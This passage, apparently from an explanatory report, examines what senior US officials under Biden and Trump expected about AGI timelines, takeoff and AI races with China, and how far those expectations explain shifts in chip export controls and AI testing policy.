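# What senior US officials expected of AGI under Biden and Trump, and how far it explains the change in AI policy

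## The officials, their posts and the terms they used

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task a person can do. Several officials who shaped AI policy under President Joe Biden, from 2021 to 2025, expected AGI within a few years. The advisers Donald Trump brought into the White House in January 2025 called that expectation wrong and harmful. Policy changed at about the same time. The Biden administration had restricted sales of advanced computer chips and set up a government office to test new AI models. The Trump administration turned to selling American AI abroad and speeding its use at home, but part of the earlier policy came back in 2026, while Trump was still president.

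The policy may have changed because new people brought new beliefs about AGI. Checking this takes care, because talk of AGI mixes several beliefs that a person can hold separately, and because many of the people who held them had no legal power to make decisions.

### The vocabulary

AGI has no agreed definition. Some speakers mean a system that could do most desk jobs about as well as the people who now do them, while others mean one that outperforms the best experts in every field. Two people who agree on every fact about the technology can therefore give dates for AGI that are years apart. An estimate of when AGI will arrive is called an AGI timeline, and a "short" timeline usually means a few years.

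Transformative AI is a wider term that covers any AI that would have very large effects on the economy or military power, whether or not it counts as AGI. A program that could only break into computer networks, but did so better than any human team, might be transformative, though it would fall well short of AGI.

Takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises very quickly because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. A takeoff might end in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. But in September 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to call AI of any kind "Super Intelligence", or SI. The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October, described in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), is a task force on AI in general, so its name is not evidence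 that anyone in the government expects superintelligence.

"Doomer" is a dismissive label for someone who warns of catastrophe from AI. It does not indicate how soon that person expects AGI.

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Governments took an interest in compute largely because of the scaling laws, which researchers described in 2020 and which relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it. If more chips predictably produce better models, a government that controls the chips has some influence over who gets the models. Its main tool is export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods, here AI chips and the tools for making them, to certain countries.

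### Four questions that run together

An official who says that AGI is near, or that it is a fantasy, is often answering several questions at once. The first is when AGI will come. The second is whether AI progress would then speed itself up, which is called a takeoff. It might not, even if AGI comes soon, because AI that could do a researcher's job might still have to wait for new chips, electricity and experiments that cannot be sped up. The third is whether one company or country would pull decisively ahead. A takeoff makes this more likely, since a lead of a few months could widen into a gap that no rival can close, but much also depends on how easily rivals can copy the work and on who puts it to use. The fourth is how dangerous AGI would be, which is separate from timing, since a person can expect AGI soon and think it mostly benign, or expect it much later and think it catastrophic.

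Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, expected very powerful AI soon. But in an interview recorded in late 2025, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he denied that building the best models would settle the contest with China. He compared AI to the tank, which the British and French invented in the First World War but the Germans worked out how to use in the Second. He said a lead in compute "buys us time", but the country earns no credit if it wastes that time. He also said he would never advise a nation to stake its whole future on superintelligence, though he wouldn't advise it to give up first place in AI either.

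Officials' beliefs about AGI are also only loosely tied to the policies they favoured. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the 2022 chip controls did not need any assumption about AGI, and that officials had justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons work and code-breaking, which use the same chips. He was defending his own work three years later, so his account is weaker evidence of officials' motives than a document from 2022 would be. But whatever his motives, somebody who thinks AGI is decades away can favour strict chip controls, and somebody who expects it in three years can oppose them, for instance because they believe the controls will only push China to build its own chips.

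### Who advises and who decides

A president can bind federal agencies with an executive order, and the next president can cancel it with another. Biden signed his main order on AI, Executive Order 14110, on October 30, 2023, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office. Most of the White House staff who worked on AI could only draft, argue and recommend.

The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's forum for foreign and military policy. Its staff, under the national security adviser, prepares choices for the president and tries to settle disputes between departments. The staff cannot itself ban the sale of a chip, but Buchanan's account of the 2022 controls illustrates how it sometimes gets its way. A small group that included him and Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the NSC, arrived in 2021 convinced that compute mattered. Jake Sullivan, the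 national security adviser, heard them out while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most of the attention. The controls did not come out until October 2022, after long arguments between agencies. Buchanan recalled that at one meeting somebody told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory, but the people in the room were doing practice. He had wanted stricter controls than those adopted.

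The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is a White House office of about 150 people that Congress created in 1976 to advise the president. Its director is usually also the president's science adviser. Arati Prabhakar held both posts under Biden, and Michael Kratsios holds them under Trump. *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026) still describes Kratsios as director in November 2026. OSTP can write plans and coordinate research, but it does not license exports or approve models. Kratsios also co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel drawn largely from industry and universities. Its task is to advise and make recommendations, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026).

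"Czar" is an informal title for an official whom the president puts in charge of one subject. It carries no legal authority, and the holder's influence depends on the president's trust. In December 2024, Trump chose the investor David Sacks for a new post covering AI and cryptocurrency and announced that Sacks would "guide policy" in both areas, as quoted in Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). The post was in OSTP, as was that of Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist and the senior policy adviser on AI. The Milken Institute's short biography, *Sriram Krishnan*, credits him as a key architect of the administration's AI Action Plan.

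Sacks was a special government employee, a status for temporary staff that the law limits to 130 working days in any 365. He could hold the job for fourteen months because he did not serve the days consecutively, as Mitchell (2026) explains in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. Accounts of his exit conflict. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* cites a senior White House adviser as saying that Sacks would keep his duties as czar alongside his role on PCAST. But Sacks said on television on March 26, 2026 that his time was up, as Reuters reported, and an administration official confirmed it to Mitchell. The table below uses Sacks's account. In October 2026, after he had left the post, the Axios reporter Curi (2026) still counted him among the people pulling policy away from regulation, in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.

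The White House chief of staff has no special authority over AI either, but largely controls what reaches the president and in what form. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, worked in that office, and Buchanan said that Reed, Sullivan and Biden gave his team political cover. Buchanan later moved to a role alongside the chief of staff's office, where he said he had more control, and made hiring a priority. He estimated that agencies hired more than a thousand people for AI work in 2023 and 2024. Under Trump, the chief of staff is Susie Wiles.

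The Commerce Department holds legal power over chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export controls, decides on licences and pursues violators. Other departments review licence applications, and a president can direct the outcome, but a czar's memo cannot bind companies as a BIS rule does. Buchanan said the best objection to his own policy, though he never heard anyone make it, was that the government was not up to enforcing it, with BIS chronically short of money. He did not accept the objection, but he would have strengthened enforcement. Complaints about enforcement have continued under Trump. In November 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to enforce the department's controls, in a letter summarised in the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). Lutnick will testify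 on December 17 before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026).

Commerce also houses the office that tests models. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and it has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025. It can examine a frontier model if the developer agrees, and publish its findings or advise the company, but it cannot stop a release. This testing was still voluntary in October 2026, when Curi reported that reviews managed within Commerce had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

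Some of the people who mattered most to AI policy under Trump held posts that formally have little to do with AI. Vice President JD Vance runs no department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's department has no general responsibility for AI, but Curi reports that he and Wiles worked behind the scenes for some oversight of AI companies. Jay Clayton's formal powers as director of national intelligence are over the intelligence agencies. The Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 47 on July 28, 2026 (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence*, 2026), and on October 4 Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. The group answers to Trump and Wiles and has 120 days for its work, which will end with recommendations to the president. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group is currently looking at how far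 existing law can make AI companies behave responsibly.

| Official | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| *Under Biden* | | |
| Jake Sullivan | National security adviser | Jan 2021 – Jan 2025 |
| Ben Buchanan | White House technology posts, later special adviser on AI | 2021 – Jan 2025 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior NSC official for technology and national security | 2021 – Jan 2025 |
| Bruce Reed | White House deputy chief of staff | Jan 2021 – Jan 2025 |
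| Gina Raimondo | Secretary of commerce | Mar 2021 – Jan 2025 |
| Arati Prabhakar | OSTP director and science adviser | Oct 2022 – Jan 2025 |
| *Under Trump* | | |
| David Sacks | Special adviser ("czar") for AI and crypto | Jan 2025 – Mar 2026 |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior policy adviser on AI | Jan 2025 – Jun 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | Science adviser; OSTP director | since Jan 2025; since Mar 2025 |
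| JD Vance | Vice president | since Jan 2025 |
| Howard Lutnick | Secretary of commerce | since Feb 2025 |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | since Jan 2025 |
| Scott Bessent | Secretary of the treasury | since Jan 2025 |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence; head of the AI task force | confirmed Jul 2026; since Oct 2026 |

The month given for the end of Krishnan's tenure comes from his departure announcement, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

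### The change to be explained

In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term, BIS issued the Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers for access to US AI chips. It was the most far-reaching version of the Biden policy. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025 and dropped "safety" from the testing institute's name in June. It then made selling American chips and models abroad a goal in itself. Every Biden official in the table had left by the time Trump took office, so the beliefs at the top of the government changed at the same time as the party in power, the president's friends and donors, and his aims in trade with China. Any of these could have changed the policy. The events of 2026 help a little to separate these possible causes, because Sacks and Krishnan left their posts and an Anthropic model called Mythos alarmed the government while the president and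 the party in power stayed the same.

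## What Biden's AI officials expected, and when

New beliefs about AGI can explain the 2025 change in policy only if Biden's officials had expected AGI soon. Ben Buchanan was the clearest in saying that he expected it soon, but he said so in March 2025, six weeks after leaving the White House. In office, he and his colleagues were more guarded. They thought fast progress was likely and AGI within a few years was possible enough to prepare for.

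### From computing power to a forecast

Buchanan came to AI from the study of cyber operations. He told ChinaTalk that he became interested in AI in 2014 or 2015, and that between 2018 and 2020, as researchers worked out the scaling laws, he became convinced of its importance for international affairs. The strongest evidence, he said, was a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and colleagues. They trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next word of a text. The error was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the error by about 11%. That improvement is modest, but the pattern held over a very wide range of compute, and a company could use it to estimate in advance what a bigger model would gain. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, persuaded Buchanan that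 investing in bigger models would pay off in practice.

That summer he wrote an article for the journal Foreign Affairs, available in full in Majalla as *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*. He argued that AI depends on data, algorithms and compute, and that policymakers were obsessed with data and neglected compute, even though the compute used in the top AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. The United States also had leverage over compute. A new chip factory cost more than $20 billion, and some of the machines inside it cost more than $100 million each. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90% of the market for such equipment, while China still imported 84% of its chips.

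Buchanan therefore proposed export controls, but he warned that cutting off chips might only help China's own chip industry by sparing it Western competition, so he thought restricting chipmaking equipment was more promising. He also thought the time to act was running out.

The article contains no forecast of AGI, so it doesn't show when Buchanan expected it, or whether he expected it at all. When he described what GPT-3 could do, he wrote about trivia questions, grammar and short stories. The article is good evidence that, before he had any policy to defend, he thought compute would matter to national power.

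Tarun Chhabra told ChinaTalk that the small group that entered the White House with him in 2021 included Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. Several people behind the chip controls had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET also published *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, Buchanan's longer paper on the same argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, also names Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford. So at least one of these people had thought about extreme outcomes from technology well before GPT-3. But where people used to work is weak evidence of what they believed, and even weaker evidence of what their colleagues believed.

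Buchanan said that in 2021 he held hypotheses he thought were sound but could not prove to anyone, and his superiors needed persuading. Jake Sullivan recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* that demonstrations of language models early in his tenure had impressed him more than descriptions did. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, Sullivan set up a multi-agency planning exercise in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might go, with scenarios ranging from trade wars to real wars and perhaps the arrival of AGI. If that is right, senior officials were discussing AGI in the year of the first chip controls, though as one possibility among many.

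### Why they thought it could come soon

The officials based their case on trends. The scaling laws had held for five years by Buchanan's count. Better algorithms, more efficient chips, higher research spending and more training data had all improved AI, and all four trends were continuing. AI was also becoming broader. Earlier systems each did one job, such as recognising faces, but a large language model could write code, translate and answer questions about chemistry. This mattered more to the forecast than record scores on any single task, because breadth separates AGI from a very good specialised program.

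In late 2025, Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he saw no sign of AI progress slowing and thought it might be speeding up. He cited AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a faster way to multiply matrices, one of the main operations in training AI. He called it the best evidence so far of AI helping to build better AI, which is how a takeoff would begin.

Government is also slow, as Buchanan's group had seen during the long argument over the chip controls. If AGI might be three years away, officials who wait for proof before they start work will probably be too late. Officials can accept this argument if they think there is a fair chance of AGI soon, even if they don't think it likely.

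The scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, but no formula converts that accuracy into the ability to run a laboratory or try a court case. To expect AGI by a given year, the officials had to assume that useful abilities would keep appearing as prediction error fell, as they had since GPT-3. That assumption was the weak point of the forecast. It was reasonable in 2024, but well-informed people disagreed with it.

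### What they said in office

The best record of the administration's official view is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of orders to the national security agencies that Buchanan worked on and Biden signed on October 24, 2024. Its opening section acknowledges that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but states that the drivers of recent AI progress "show little sign of abating". It lists the same drivers as the officials' case above. It adds that AI of the current kind "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose".

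That is an assumption of steady progress from known causes. The section gives no date, does not mention AGI, and uses the cautious word "may". The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), is firmer. It gives the memorandum's "fundamental premise" as being that advances at the frontier of AI will have significant implications for national security "in the near future". This is a claim about transformative AI, which a person could accept while thinking AGI is decades away.

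Biden's memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The institute was to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or "automate development and deployment of other models" with such dangerous abilities. Officials probably would not have asked for that last check within six months if they had considered self-improving AI a fantasy, though they did not necessarily expect to find it. The deadline fell in April 2025, after Biden's term. He had signed the memorandum twelve days before the election, so much of the work was left to whoever won.

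Most of the memorandum was about other things. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in CNAS (2024) that much of it dealt with the risk of falling behind competitors and the need for the government to adopt AI faster.

In a speech presenting the memorandum the same day, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) said that AI was moving faster than other technologies, and that an application could look fundamentally different six weeks later. He also said that the experts he had consulted over four years disagreed about what came next. Some expected capabilities to keep growing exponentially and build on themselves, perhaps "well within this decade". Others thought AI had reached a plateau or soon would, and that the work of applying existing systems would matter most. Sullivan did not take a side, and said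 his job was to make sure that the government was ready for "the entire spectrum of possibilities".

His tone grew more urgent as he prepared to leave office. At a White House briefing on January 13, 2025, a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat facing the next administration. The Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025) reported that he pointed to the "breathtaking speed" with which AI would transform the world, rather than to China or Russia. A few days later, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he telephoned two journalists to warn that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America came out ahead.

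The article's most striking language, including a reference to "potentially God-like powers", is the journalists' paraphrase. In his own words, Sullivan listed the spread of lethal weapons, the loss of jobs and an avalanche of misinformation, all of which AI could cause without being AGI. He also said that he was "not an AI doomer". Axios added that Biden's top officials had other worries about AI, but in background conversations they always came back to China and said that every move was meant to keep it from winning. Sullivan could therefore have felt this urgency without expecting AGI, since losing a race to China over transformative AI would have been alarming enough.

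### The interview with Ezra Klein

On March 4, 2025, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein released a podcast episode with Buchanan under the title "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". The Ezra Klein Show's description of the episode explains how it came about. For a couple of months, people at AI companies, independent researchers and former White House officials had been telling Klein that AGI would arrive during Trump's term and that the country was not ready. Buchanan was one of those who got in touch. Klein chose him partly because he had been at the centre of AI policy for years, and partly because he had no connection to an AI company. (By late 2025, as Buchanan disclosed to ChinaTalk, he was advising Anthropic and other companies, so his later statements lack that second recommendation.)

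Buchanan defined AGI as "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do", as quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*. According to *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)*, the Marketing AI Institute's summary of the episode, he thought AGI was likely to arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The forecast in the show's description is somewhat looser, because it covers AGI "or something like" it. In Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that Buchanan expected transformative AI before the end of the decade. That forecast would be easier to fulfil, because it allows more time and does not require AGI.

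Buchanan expected AGI to bring profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities, so he thought the United States had to stay ahead. He said his team had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after they left office and that their successors would have to handle. That foundation included the chip controls, which he said had gained time, and institutions such as the AI Safety Institute, which he said would give the next administration, of either party, a better start in managing the technology. He has also said the chip controls would make sense whether or not AGI was coming.

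Klein thought the administration had done very little to restrain a technology that, he had just heard, was two or three years away and perhaps the most transformative in human history. Everything was voluntary, and the government had asked companies only to share safety data. Even so, investors such as Marc Andreessen had attacked the Biden team fiercely. Klein wondered whether the two sides disagreed about any policy, or only about the mood in which to discuss AI. He asked why, if AI was so important, nobody could explain what to do about it apart from controlling chips.

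Buchanan replied that the government needed some "intellectual humility" and should understand what it is doing and why before it acts. He thought it was consistent to conclude from the lines on a graph that AGI was coming soon and still have no "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. The new administration would have to decide how much to regulate as the technology arrived.

This answer is coherent, because someone can be confident that a major change is coming without knowing its particular effects. But it left the hardest decisions to people Buchanan's team could not choose, a problem he did not dwell on. Even Buchanan, whose forecast was the most explicit of any Biden official's, had not concluded from it that the government should place binding limits on American AI companies. A successor who rejected his forecast would therefore have had fewer AGI policies to undo than the angry debate suggested.

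### How far his colleagues agreed

The title of Klein's episode is stronger than the evidence supports. Klein had heard similar forecasts from other former White House officials, but he did not name them in the episode's description, and the officials who have spoken publicly differ from Buchanan and from one another.

Sullivan is the most important case. More than six months after he left office, the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked how "AGI-pilled" he was, meaning how convinced he was that AGI was near. Sullivan answered that powerful AI within a couple of years was "a distinct possibility", and that he had made policy on that basis. But he did not think it was inevitable, or certain to come by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. He admitted that he struggled with abstractions such as self-improving AI producing a nation of geniuses in a data centre, and called the existential questions "too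 imponderable at the moment". When the host suggested that he worried less about such risks, Sullivan said he took them seriously but felt better equipped to deal with cyberattacks and lost jobs.

Sullivan's answer in the 2025 interview closely matches his October 2024 speech, so it probably reflects what he thought in office and not a view he formed after leaving. He was still making the same argument in January 2026, when he and Feldman wrote in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a sound strategy has to allow for several futures, including one in which AI races towards superintelligence and one in which its progress stays uneven (Sullivan and Feldman 2026). Sullivan seems to have been undecided throughout, and he had far more power than Buchanan.

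OSTP, the White House science office, had different priorities. In a March 2023 speech reported by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), its director, Arati Prabhakar, said that AI needed to do "much more than just serve business interests". In June 2024 she hosted an event on using AI for public purposes, which she discussed with Hendrix (2024) in *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*. In E&E News' *Her job*, she looked back on her office's early work on AI and named safety and security as concerns, but also discrimination, privacy, civil liberties and employment. These are mostly problems that existing systems already cause.

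Prabhakar's statements show that much of the administration's work on AI had reasons unrelated to AGI. Biden's 2023 executive order, which grew out of the conversations she described, covered that whole range of concerns. Her statements don't show that she was sceptical about AGI, since a person can give priority to discrimination by today's software and still expect AGI in three years. Transformer lists OSTP, along with CSET, as a place where the people behind the chip controls had overlapped, so OSTP was not a separate camp.

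The AI Safety Institute had a narrower focus. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said it concentrated on advanced AI, especially frontier models, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. That brings the institute's work closer to Buchanan's concerns, but it is not a forecast of AGI. Sullivan recalled in his speech that Biden liked to say the next ten years would bring more technological change than the last fifty, but that is not a forecast of AGI either.

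The public record contains one explicit forecast of AGI within a few years. The national security adviser thought it possible and planned for it, while the science adviser focused largely on other issues. More officials may have shared Buchanan's view in private, but a private belief that their orders did not depend on would explain little of the policy.

### Objections, and how the forecast has fared

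Marcus responded to the episode almost immediately. He put the chance of AGI within two to three years at near zero, mainly because AI still lacked abilities he thought AGI would need. These were applying an abstract rule to cases unlike anything in the training data, reasoning reliably with abstractions, keeping facts about individuals straight without inventing any, and understanding complex sentences. He had published the same list in 2001. As evidence that AI still struggled to apply abstract rules to unfamiliar cases, he pointed to tests in which a recent OpenAI model often failed to multiply very long numbers, which a calculator does without error. A system that had learned the rule for multiplication would not get worse as the numbers got longer. He thought it far-fetched that researchers would suddenly solve all of these problems after failing to do so for a quarter of a century.

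He also argued that AI companies, which need investors to believe that AGI is close, had fooled many people in government who were not technical experts. Buchanan's history partly counters this, because he formed his view of compute from published research in 2020, when he was at a think tank. But that research came from OpenAI, so he was never fully independent of the industry.

Marcus's third complaint was about planning. Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick had wanted policymakers to treat near-term AGI as a real possibility. Marcus replied that people in senior positions already did, and that the neglected possibility was that AGI was not coming soon. He welcomed Buchanan's remark about humility as a sign of doubt, but Klein wrote to him that Buchanan had probably meant uncertainty about what to do, not about when AGI would come. Marcus conceded that Klein might be right, and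 the rest of Buchanan's answer supports that reading.

The complaint is only half fair to the Biden administration. Sullivan had told military officers that a plateau was a serious possibility, and getting agencies to use AI faster, a main aim of the memorandum, would be worthwhile even if models stopped improving. Electricity better supports Marcus's complaint. In the same speech, Sullivan called for tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of new clean power for AI data centres within a few years. If AI had stalled, building much of that would have been a very expensive mistake.

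Lee raised a more practical difficulty when he asked what it means for policymakers to take AGI seriously, as many people want them to. Klein had asked the same question, and Buchanan gave him the best available answer, which is that an official can build the capacity to test models and keep a lead in chips before knowing which rules will be needed. That is enough for the first few years of a forecast but much less helpful in the last one. The AI Now Institute, a research group, goes further in *The AGI Mythology*, arguing that talk of an unstoppable race to AGI gives governments an excuse to ignore the harm AI is already doing, and that the Biden and Trump administrations both helped American companies compete in that race. Prabhakar's work partly answers this criticism for the Biden years.

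By December 2026, Buchanan's expectations had held up better than Marcus's. Progress had not reached a plateau. AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and the best systems often finished programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In March 2025, Marcus had written that AI would not replace the best humans within a few years and was a very long way from matching the originality of top scientists. Less than two years later, it had produced mathematical results that any of them would have been proud of.

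Buchanan's forecast runs until January 2029 and has not yet come true. His definition requires AI that can do almost any cognitive task, but AI in late 2026 is much stronger where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, than in open-ended research. It also still confidently gets simple facts wrong. In August 2026, CNAS (2026) said that AI's steady progress was contributing to forecasts of near-term AGI, and advised the government to track how close AGI was.

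## What Trump's AI advisers said about AGI in 2025

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan most clearly attacked the idea of imminent AGI in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. By then the Trump administration had been arguing against AI safety rules for six months, on grounds that had little to do with when AGI would arrive. The two advisers also disputed more than Ben Buchanan's forecast. Between them, they rejected the claims that AI was about to start rapidly improving itself, that it would put huge numbers of people out of work, and that the public's distrust of it was genuine.

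### From Paris to the "doomer cult"

Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, three weeks before Ezra Klein released his interview with Buchanan. Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* that Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said it would be won with power plants and chip factories. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists his four priorities: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI, and making sure workers benefit from it.

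None of those priorities depends on a particular date for AGI. An official who expected it in 2027 could have given much the same speech, and would have had more reason to build power plants quickly.

Vance came closer to the question of AGI when he talked about work. He said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who feared it would replace workers had missed the point, according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. Read literally, that is a bolder forecast than anything Sacks wrote later, because it covers all future AI. But Vance was promising that AI would make people more productive, and he did not base that promise on any limit to what AI could do. He also compared AI to the steam engine (Adamson and Madhani 2025, for the Associated Press), which suggests that he expected AI to be transformative, whatever he thought of AGI. *Vance Outlines an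 Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges 2025) quotes him as saying he did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window".

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also focused on regulation. In September 2025 he told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, a position consistent with any view of when AGI will arrive.

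Sacks discussed jobs on June 10, 2025, at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington, which Nextgov's *Trump’s AI and Crypto Czar touts AI policy that prioritizes U.S. proliferation* (2025) also covered. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. Struyk's *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears* reports that Sacks did not believe this, because he thought it "very hard to replace a human job entirely" and easier to replace parts of one. Quartz's *Trump AI czar doesn't think the tech will lead to a 'giant* reports his argument that past technologies had worked the same way, with machines leaving the country with fewer farmers but not with permanent mass unemployment.

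He blamed the gloomier forecasts on a "doomer cult", which he said favoured restrictive rules, underestimated growth and overestimated job losses. HCAMag's *White House AI czar downplays AI's impact on employment* adds that he accused the group of contradicting itself about AI's effect on GDP. That criticism has some merit. If AI could do the work of a fifth of the labour force, output would probably be rising very fast, so anyone who predicts mass unemployment in an otherwise ordinary economy needs to explain why growth would not be higher.

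In June, Sacks could see AI raising US economic growth to 4 or 5% a year, roughly double the usual rate of recent decades and enough to count as transformative AI. He also expected better chips to bring significantly more intelligent models, and he compared resisting AI to telling the tides to stop. He sounded more impressed by the pace of progress than he would in August. He put China only three to six months behind. CIO Dive reported that he told the audience "we're losing this perception battle" to "AI doomerism" and asked them to organise and speak up for the industry.

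### GPT-5 and the mood in Washington

OpenAI had encouraged high hopes for GPT-5. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, as Goldman (2025) recalled in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*. But the new model, released in early August, was an incremental improvement. The component that chose which version of the model answered each question broke at launch, OpenAI set tight limits on use, and many users disliked the new personality. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things", according to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*. That summer he also called AGI "not a super-useful term".

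Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from its name. OpenAI had taught people to expect that a new number meant a bigger model and far more compute, but GPT-5 was not much bigger than earlier models, so it was a poor test of whether bigger models would still bring large gains. METR, a group that tests AI systems, tracks progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can finish. Transformer pointed out that GPT-5 fell exactly on the exponential trend of earlier models on that measure.

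Other evidence supported the sceptics. METR had just found that AI agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could use without changes, because the testing, formatting or general quality was poor. Automatic scoring may therefore have made AI look more useful than it was. Later in 2025, a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published a measure of AGI that covers ten kinds of cognitive ability. GPT-5 scored 57%, well short of a well-educated adult (Fortune, 2026), though a single score cannot show how fast the gap is closing.

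Transformer warned that policymakers would overlook all of this, conclude that AI was slowing down, and stop preparing for transformative AI. It expected people like Sacks to get a false sense of security. That may have happened, but GPT-5 only gave Sacks fresh evidence for a position he already held. He had attacked the doomers in June, and said in the same talk that he wanted the world to adopt American technology. The administration had already rescinded the Diffusion rule in May.

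### Sacks's case against a takeoff

Sacks posted his argument on X on August 9, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces it in full, with an endorsement from the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen liked GPT-5 but thought it counted against extreme scenarios, including utopian ones.

Sacks said that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". By his account, they predicted that the leading model would improve itself, pull far ahead of its rivals and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the best models scored similarly on standard tests, and companies kept overtaking one another with each release, which "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid takeoff. He added that models were becoming specialised, with different strengths in areas such as coding and mathematics.

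Sacks was addressing two of the four questions that people confuse in debates about AGI: whether AI would speed up its own progress, and whether one company would pull decisively ahead. He was not addressing when AGI would come, which is a separate question because several companies could reach it within months of one another. He was right that a company whose AI was rapidly improving its own successors should have been widening its lead, and that no company was doing so in August 2025. But most people who forecast a takeoff expected it to begin later, once AI could do most of a researcher's job. Until then, they would expect the leading companies to be close together, as Sacks observed.

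His case is stronger if he concedes that a takeoff might happen. Rivals were catching up within months, so ideas, chips and skilled people must have been spreading quickly through the industry, and they might go on spreading after AI began to do the research. All the leading companies would then speed up together. Sacks quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power among many combinations of people and AI rather than one dominant AGI. Sacks also saw a major role for open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, and which he reckoned offered 80 to 90% of the capability for 10 to 20% of the cost. (The missing part could matter a great deal if it included, say, the ability to break into computer networks.)

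He also wrote that the most likely dystopia was one in which corporate and state power combined to use AI for censorship and control. He was reassured that five American companies were competing at the frontier, though Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, could not tell which five he meant. Someone with this fear might see close cooperation between the government and a few AI companies as dangerous, even when it was done in the name of safety. That would be reason enough to oppose part of Biden's programme, whatever he believed about AGI.

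Sacks's comments on the limits of models are the part of the post most relevant to timing. He wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people had to supply context and detailed prompts, check the results and repeat the process many times before a business got much value from them. Borrowing another idea from Srinivasan, he said that AI worked "middle-to-middle", meaning that a person has to start and finish the job.

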